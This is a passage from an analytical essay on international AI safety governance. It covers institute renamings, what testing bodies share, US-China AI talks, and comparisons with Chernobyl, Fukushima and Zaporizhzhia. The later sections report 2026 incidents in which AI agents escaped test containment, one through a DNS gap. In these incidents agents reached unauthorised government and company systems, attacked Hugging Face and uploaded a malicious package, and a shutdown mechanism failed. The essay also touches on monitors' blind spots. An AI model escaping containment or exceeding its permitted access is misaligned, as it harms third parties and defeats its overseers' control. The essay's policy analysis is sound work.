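The guide also sensibly warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to measure whatever a machine can easily score, even if that is not what they wanted to know.

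The guide excludes tests of safeguards, of AI agents, and of whether a model can do an expert's job. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Someone worried about loss of control most needs the tests of propensity and agents, while someone worried about terrorists most needs the tests of safeguards and of help to beginners. The guide therefore leaves out the hard part of both safety and security, and its most obvious user is a company or ministry that wants to compare models before buying one.

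The network can fairly argue that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and need help with those first. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), says that the members will turn to agents next. But the joint exercise of July 2025 had already tested agents for fraud and cyber-attacks, so the 2026 guide went back to an easier subject.

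Security policy does not explain this retreat well, because the subjects the members dropped from their joint work include those that security officials care about most. Those officials may prefer to discuss them with fewer partners. It is also possible that ten governments with different views of AI could agree on little besides statistics.

### What institutes can safely share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a method for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell their partners. These two institutes know more than the others because most frontier companies work in their countries. For any piece of information that would be useful to the network, officials would ask whether it could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security if it leaked, and whether it includes anything sensitive or proprietary.

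If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need a separate decision each time. Thurnherr sorted the main kinds of information accordingly:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early results of safety research | Reports of cyber-attacks on AI companies |
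| Standards for evaluations and for managing risk | Forecasts of what models will be able to do | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect | Detailed methods for testing dangerous abilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Model weights and other company secrets |

Sharing has practical benefits for the institute that does it. If governments agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Smaller institutes can also take on part of the work. Thurnherr also identified less obvious drawbacks, including the risk that nobody notices a mistake in methods that every institute has adopted.

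The joint exercises of 2024 and 2025 belong in the second column because participants had to exchange detailed methods and compare results. The network's published work since December 2025 falls almost entirely in the first, so cooperation among the ten members has become safer and less informative.

Thurnherr's reasons for caution would apply whatever the institutes were called. The paper still calls both bodies AI Safety Institutes, and it advises them to withhold the third column mainly because companies would stop cooperating with an institute that let their secrets out, and because leaks could help rival states. The Canadian institute, which has kept "safety" in its name, took a similar position in 2026, arguing for as much openness as possible about methods but for withholding test questions on weapons and cyber-attacks, and details of successful jailbreaks. Critics who blame all such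 secrecy on a security mandate therefore overstate its effect. The pause that White House officials imposed on American public reports in June 2026 supports their case better, because it also stopped information that Thurnherr would have shared.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

Outside the network, governments first split openly at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

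Kyle renamed the British institute three days after the government refused to sign the Paris text, so the new name did not cause the refusal. The government gave much the same reason for both decisions. This is the best example of a single policy change leading to both a new name and weaker cooperation. It is weak evidence of a retreat from safety, however, because some safety researchers had also criticised the text for saying so little about serious risks.

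The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the non-binding declaration. NIST had said beforehand that the American institute would use the network's discussions there to "advocate for U.S. interests". India cared more about access to AI than about catastrophe. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and other developing countries safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power.

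Vaishnaw was writing in a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Governments at the Bletchley Park summit had asked for this series, and the British institute, together with a research institute in Montreal, supplies much of its secretariat. The list of governments that nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. The British institute, though now named for security, thus helps to run a safety review with a Chinese adviser, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new name cut Britain off from China.

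The review's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition covered only risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues say the narrower scope lets the review complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

The General Assembly set up that panel in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and do not recommend policy. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, including China, which is not in the network. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The Trump administration objects to global governance in many fields besides AI, and would surely have opposed a UN panel whatever it called its own institute.

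### China outside the network

China has never belonged to the network. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it presented its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association brings together existing universities and research bodies and can speak for China at scientific meetings, but it has not taken part in the network's joint tests.

China has put more effort into institutions it designed itself. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference there, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, Kynge (2026) sees an attempt to set the rules for AI while Chinese models catch up with American ones.

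Some of the more practical Chinese proposals come from the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing with close ties to the Chinese government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, leads the organisation's AI safety programme with Chinese researchers. In the 2025 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh called for a system centred on the United Nations and said that export controls and "technological blockades" were narrowing the space for cooperation. Their complaint is about chips, and Washington began restricting China's access to those in 2022, before any of the institutes existed.

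The next report, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, appeared in November 2026 and has more to offer a testing institute. It proposes that countries coordinate in five areas:

1. Safety evaluations, so that evidence from one country is comparable with evidence from another and others can review it.
2. Verification, so that outsiders can check whether developers keep their safety promises.
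3. Incident reports and joint responses, so that a failure in one place helps to protect people elsewhere.
4. Rules for AI agents and downloadable models, including ways to trace who is responsible for harm.
5. Help for countries that lack testing tools and expertise.

The programme reviewed 24 countries and found that most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The review did not cover military AI. Qiao and colleagues state that their conclusions do not represent any country's position, including China's.

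Even so, the first proposal is close to what the network has been doing since San Diego. British, American and Chinese specialists now publish similar advice on making tests comparable, but they work in separate groups. Under Thurnherr's scheme, evaluation standards carry little risk, so the network's members could invite Chinese testers to discuss methods without revealing much. They did not invite them in 2024 either, before any of the institutes were renamed.

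### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The largest change since the renamings was toward more cooperation, the opposite of what critics expected. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the talks lapsed until Trump and Xi Jinping revived them in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governing the technology.

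Security was one argument for AI talks between the United States and China. Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) reported that former American officials believed the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) that the United States was open to discussing shared risks.

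Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed the alert system. Bessent argued that the two countries should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That made agreement easier, because neither side had to concede anything where they compete most fiercely. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that some experts thought the two governments could cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

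Trump and Xi approved both a regular dialogue and the alert channel at the White House later that week, although their governments publicly used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

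Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments created the institutes to work on this subject. If the exchange takes place, American and Chinese officials will discuss pre-release tests directly, which they never did through the network.

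There are good reasons to doubt how much U.S.-China cooperation on AI will achieve. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reports that China's own summary did not mention tests before release. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel, how serious an incident had to be, or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt call from Washington would help only if officials in Beijing already had a reason to believe it.

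Trump has also said he is reluctant to add new safeguards because he wants to preserve the American lead. The alert channel suits that position, since it is for governments to admit to accidents after they happen and does not require any company to slow down.

These talks show that a government can remove "safety" from its institute's name, treat Chinese models as a threat, and still negotiate with China about the dangers of AI. The American renaming did not cause the talks. They began eleven months later, led by the Treasury, after the accidents and cyber-attacks of 2026 had alarmed both governments. It is unclear what the institute will contribute, though its staff know how to test a model before release and Treasury officials presumably do not.

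### The Manchester Compact

Britain has tried to find a role between the two powers. In September 2026 Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker that could use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, the day he had the AI Security Institute's letter published, Burnham gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails":

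- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

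The first of these is about safety, and only the last deals directly with misuse. Burnham's office described the compact as an agreement on "AI safety", although the institute that will draft much of the detail has "security" in its name. It promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise "to other countries", without limiting the offer to allies. In February 2025 Kyle had promised to share its results "with our allies". The institute had the same name both times, so its choice of partners seems to depend more on the prime minister and the state of the world than on its name. The offer is weak evidence, though, unless the institute actually works with a country outside Britain's alliances.

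The G20 has one advantage over the network for this purpose, which is that China is a member. But it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or weaken it until it has little effect. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of both countries. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement without the two countries would mostly bind countries that have no such models to control.

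Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had suggested a more modest course two months earlier. It urged Britain to help other middle powers, meaning influential countries that are not superpowers, to work together. Britain could pursue both plans. A group that included Japan, France, India and South Korea would have more influence in Washington and Beijing than Britain has alone, and several of those countries already have institutes that have tested models together.

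Of the three guardrails, the Americans will probably accept the first most readily. Bessent has said that he wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command", and Chinese officials have long spoken of keeping AI under human control. The second overlaps with the alert channel, but would require companies to inform the public as well as governments. The third is the most difficult. The Trump administration has kept every test voluntary and has not published the framework under which it tests models, and China would have to let outsiders examine its companies too.

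The newsletter Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) reports that G20 members, including China, approved American-backed guidelines in September that favour flexible governance and warn against strict rules. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham will therefore be asking Trump and Xi for independent checks on their companies while Britain still relies on voluntary access to the models its own institute tests.

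## How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with Chernobyl includes the claim that governments made reactor safety a shared technical subject after 1986 and have been moving AI safety in the opposite direction since 2025. It also includes the hope that AI could still follow the nuclear path. A few differences between reactors and AI models weaken both, but most weaken only the hope, because governments can move away from cooperation even where it was always going to be difficult.

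### The accidents of 2026

When Kyle and Lutnick renamed their institutes in 2025, no AI accident had been nearly as severe as Chernobyl. The claim is weaker because it compares what governments did after a nuclear disaster with what they did before any AI disaster. Soviet officials hid reactor accidents from their own plant directors before 1986, whereas the AI institutes had begun joint tests by the end of 2024 without a disaster to prompt them.

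Several accidents followed in 2026, most of them during tests or training:

- **June.** An OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were not open to the public. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.
- **July.** About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the website Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim.
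- **July and August.** Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three escapes, caused by badly configured networks at outside testers. Its models had reached real companies' systems and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing newspaper article.
- **September.** An OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot.

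Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI paused work twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the first pause, which lasted two weeks, the company began requiring staff to stop a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements were not enough. After AI agents escaped on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

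The September accident resembles Chernobyl in some ways. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as the nuclear industry does. The company admitted that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Soviet engineers had likewise assumed the conditions that made their control rods dangerous would never arise. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a shutdown mechanism also failed.

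These accidents did far less damage than Chernobyl, though. No one is known to have died in them, and nobody had to leave home. They are closer to the events at Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983, which could have warned the Soviet industry before the explosion. The main difference from those events is that OpenAI published its account within five days. On 1 July, *Чернобыльский момент* ("Chernobyl moment"; Кадук, 2026) still described a disaster like Chernobyl as something AI researchers feared, which remains a better description than saying that one has happened.

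Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the common description of these agents as "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. The history of Chernobyl supports the objection. The IAEA's expert panel first blamed the operators and took six years to give proper weight to the design and the institutions behind it. People who blame a "rogue" agent could similarly underestimate the role of the engineers who left a gap in a filter and the managers who approved the test.

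### The political response

Governments responded quickly but disagreed on what kind of response they wanted. France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom and called for international regulation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed any "new global governance structure", and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

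Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on the AI alert channel. Both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. This comparison with nuclear weapons fits better than one with reactors, because the two leaders treated AI accidents as a possible cause of conflict. The accidents led the rivals to cooperate, but through measures like those used in arms control.

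The companies also signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", a phrase Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) quotes with little enthusiasm. An accident can also feed rivalry. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took Anthropic's warning seriously but cautioned against using it to entrench American companies or escalate the contest with Beijing.

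### Civil and military uses of one model

After 1986, governments could discuss power stations without discussing bombs because the two are different objects. They could list the facilities a treaty covered and leave out the rest. AI models can't be separated by use in this way, because the same weights can help a doctor interpret a scan, a thief break into a bank and an officer choose a target. A data centre can run all three jobs on the same day, and an inspector walking through it could not tell them apart.

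A treaty on civil AI would therefore have to define uses instead of objects, and a government could break it without building anything new. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the US Defense Department wanted fewer limits on using a commercial model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The separation of civilian from military nuclear work was partly a political choice, however. The ministry that designed the Chernobyl reactor also ran the Soviet weapons programme, and governments agreed to discuss only its civilian work. The United States and China could similarly discuss commercial models before release and leave out military systems. Each would still suspect that the other's commercial model also had military uses. This difference makes the nuclear example harder to follow, but it does not change the direction governments have been moving in since 2025.

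### When a safety test is also dangerous knowledge

A nuclear engineer who tells a foreign colleague about a faulty valve reveals almost nothing of military value. AI testers often can't share what they know as freely. To find out whether a model can help someone make a virus, a tester has to ask the right questions, judge the answers and get the model to perform as well as it can, and someone who wanted to make the virus would need much the same skills.

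In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks in working with a rival on AI safety: advancing AI everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, revealing secrets about other technologies, and giving the rival a chance to plant a hidden weakness. Of the four areas of work they compared, verification methods and shared protocols seemed easier to cooperate on than evaluations and shared infrastructure, although the paper did not advise against cooperating on the harder two.

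Testers use techniques such as telling a model to "think step by step" to see how well it can perform. This instruction also improved models' results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. Even without the technique, a rival developer who wants a dangerous ability can use a good test's scores to measure progress.

Safety research can have the same effect. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, to make models behave better, but it also makes them more useful. A rival with better control over its AI agents could trust them with more work, including military work, whereas safer reactors gave the Soviet Union no comparable advantage.

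But some safety knowledge about a dangerous technology can be safe to share. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The better approach to AI is therefore to judge separately whether each piece of safety knowledge is dangerous to share.

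### What rivals could still share

| Kind of knowledge | What else it might give a rival | What governments could share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A working method of attack, if the weakness is still open | The cause, the effects and the repair |
| Rules for running and reporting tests | Very little | Everything |
| Questions and techniques for testing dangerous abilities | Help with weapons, or a better model | Results, or nothing |
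| Tests of what models tend to do unprompted | Answers that a developer could train a model to give | The method, with some test cases held back |
| Ways to monitor and halt a system | The monitor's blind spots, and confidence to use more agents | Procedures and general designs |
| Ways to verify computing power | Details of chips and of a data centre's defences | Tools that both sides build and inspect in the open |

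Incident reports are the closest AI equivalent to the faulty valve. A Chinese developer could learn from the escape at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent got out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An alarm sounded within 15 minutes and reached reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI then added controls at two separate layers of its network.

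None of this information would make a Chinese model more capable, but it would give the developer's engineers a reason to check their own DNS filters immediately. They could have read it all in the Beijing newspaper on 29 September, four days after OpenAI published its account. A complete record of the agent's steps would be riskier to share, since people or other models might learn from it how to find such gaps.

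Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The 1986 notification convention applies when a release of radiation may cross a border. The closest AI equivalent would be an agent acting without permission on a computer in another country. Under that rule, the United States would have had to notify Australia about the Medicare incident, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted if all the affected machines were in the United States. A rule based on damage would probably have missed the September escape, which did little harm but revealed the most about how weak the controls were.

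Governments can safely compare general test methods, as the members of the international network do, but they have good reason to keep their test questions on viruses and cyber-attacks to themselves. Early experiments suggest that a tester can keep the test data private by running the evaluation in a secure environment. In principle, China could then learn how its model scored on a British test without seeing the test, though Britain would also have to persuade China that the environment was not copying the model.

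Methods for halting an AI system deserve more attention than they get, because each government has a selfish reason to want the other's methods to work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule contains no secrets, and any company could copy it. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly evaluating the systems that supervise AI would avoid some of the risks of jointly evaluating the models themselves. The details of a particular monitor are more sensitive, since an attacker could use them to evade it.

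Governments can follow only part of the nuclear example, because AI safety information is hard to separate from information useful for an attack. That difficulty does not justify secrecy about material that would not help an attacker, such as some incident reports.

### Owners, states and outside observers

In 1986 the Soviet state owned the reactors, employed the engineers and decided what they could say in Vienna. American and Chinese companies own most of today's frontier models. The US government can tell the Chinese government about an accident only if the company has reported it, and the company may not know. In July, OpenAI did not know about its own accident until Hugging Face reported it. A treaty between governments is therefore less useful unless domestic rules require companies to report accidents.

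Private ownership has some advantages. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both asked the Security Council for international safeguards, which no head of a Soviet ministry could have done in public. Altman reminded the council that competing countries have cooperated before on a powerful new technology (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Companies can also exchange lessons directly, as nuclear plant operators have done through their own association since 1989.

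About two dozen countries operated reactors in 1986, but far fewer matter for frontier AI. Belfield estimated that governance could concentrate on five to ten large companies. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The United States and China could therefore settle a great deal between themselves.

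Small numbers can also make cooperation harder. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that worries about a partner gaining more are strongest when only two states count, since either one's gain is then the other's loss. With many states, a government that refuses to cooperate also falls behind all those that do. Unlike reactors, AI models can be downloaded, and the number of people who matter rises sharply once a company lets anyone download one, as China encourages its companies to do.

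The small number of states in the AI network also weakens the claim that the institutes have moved away from the kind of cooperation that followed Chernobyl. Reactor safety work after 1986 included both main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. The AI network of 2024 included the United States but not China, so the institutes had not reached that kind of cooperation in the first place.

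The most important difference may be how easily outsiders can detect a failure. Swedish instruments picked up the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted anything, which made denial useless. An AI accident releases no fallout for other countries to detect, and two of the companies that Anthropic's models reached noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A government that wanted to hide a similar accident might well succeed.

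Outsiders can see the data centers used to train frontier AI. Belfield expected that a frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He described a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responded too late, it might be in use for an undeclared training run. These challenges could reveal a secret project, but not an AI agent that had escaped from a permitted one.

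AI has no equivalent of the Swedish instruments that detected fallout from Chernobyl, so other countries depend on what companies and government testers choose to publish. This makes the path nuclear safety took after Chernobyl harder to follow and the critics' complaint about secrecy more serious. The Soviet government's silence in 1986 only delayed news of the accident, whereas news of an AI problem may never come out if a testing institute stays silent.

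### A large accident and a small treaty: Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The accident was far larger than anything AI has caused, and governments already had treaties, regular meetings and trained inspectors. Judging by the response to Chernobyl in 1986, this combination should have produced strong new rules.

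After the Fukushima accident in 2011, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an action plan that September, most of it voluntary. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and limit long-term contamination, and to apply the same goals when improving old ones. The United States and Russia both opposed it. American officials argued that ratification could take years and leave countries under different rules, and upgrades to old plants would have been expensive. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding.

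National security had little to do with this outcome. The United States and Russia were bitterly at odds over Ukraine at the time, yet they were on the same side in Vienna. Although they had treated nuclear safety as a technical subject for decades, they still preferred not to accept new obligations.

Fukushima also showed the limits of the existing system. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention had required effective separation between regulation and promotion since 1996. Peer review under the convention, which began in 1999, had not changed that. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, after the accident.

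Fukushima weakens the claim about direction, because it suggests that weak agreements on AI need not result from a turn toward security. It also suggests that 1986 was unusual. Governments then had no treaty on notification, but they had agreed guidelines that they could quickly turn into one. AI has neither a treaty on notification nor agreed guidelines, which is a good reason to agree on what counts as an incident before a worse one happens.

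### War at a nuclear plant: Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022, and Ukrainian staff had to keep running it under occupation. All six reactors had stopped producing power by September, but their fuel still needed cooling, and the cooling pumps relied on power lines that crossed a battlefield. The old distinction between accidents and attacks was little use to engineers there, because a failed pump was a safety problem even if a shell had caused it.

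Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, responded by treating safety and security together. His seven pillars for a plant in wartime included intact buildings, a reliable power supply and staff who could make decisions free of undue pressure. Russia was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the convention gave the agency no power to enforce the pillars. In August 2022 Russia also blocked the final document of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of its passages about the Zaporizhzhia plant.

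Even so, technical cooperation continued during the war between Russia and Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency stationed experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant from September 2022. In autumn 2025 the plant lost all outside power for about a month and relied on diesel generators for cooling. The agency arranged local ceasefires, and both armies let crews repair the lines because neither government wanted a meltdown.

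The nuclear field's shift from security to safety was therefore not permanent. War brought security concerns back 36 years after Chernobyl, and people who contrast a settled nuclear field with AI's recent change of direction leave this out. Cooperation continued, but engineers needed permission from soldiers before they could repair a power line.

An AI accident during a military crisis could be harder to handle than a nuclear one, because the evidence of whether it was a mistake or an attack would be on the two sides' own computers. At Zaporizhzhia, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect a damaged roof and report what they saw, even when they could not establish who had fired. Washington and Beijing have not appointed anyone to inspect and report on AI accidents.
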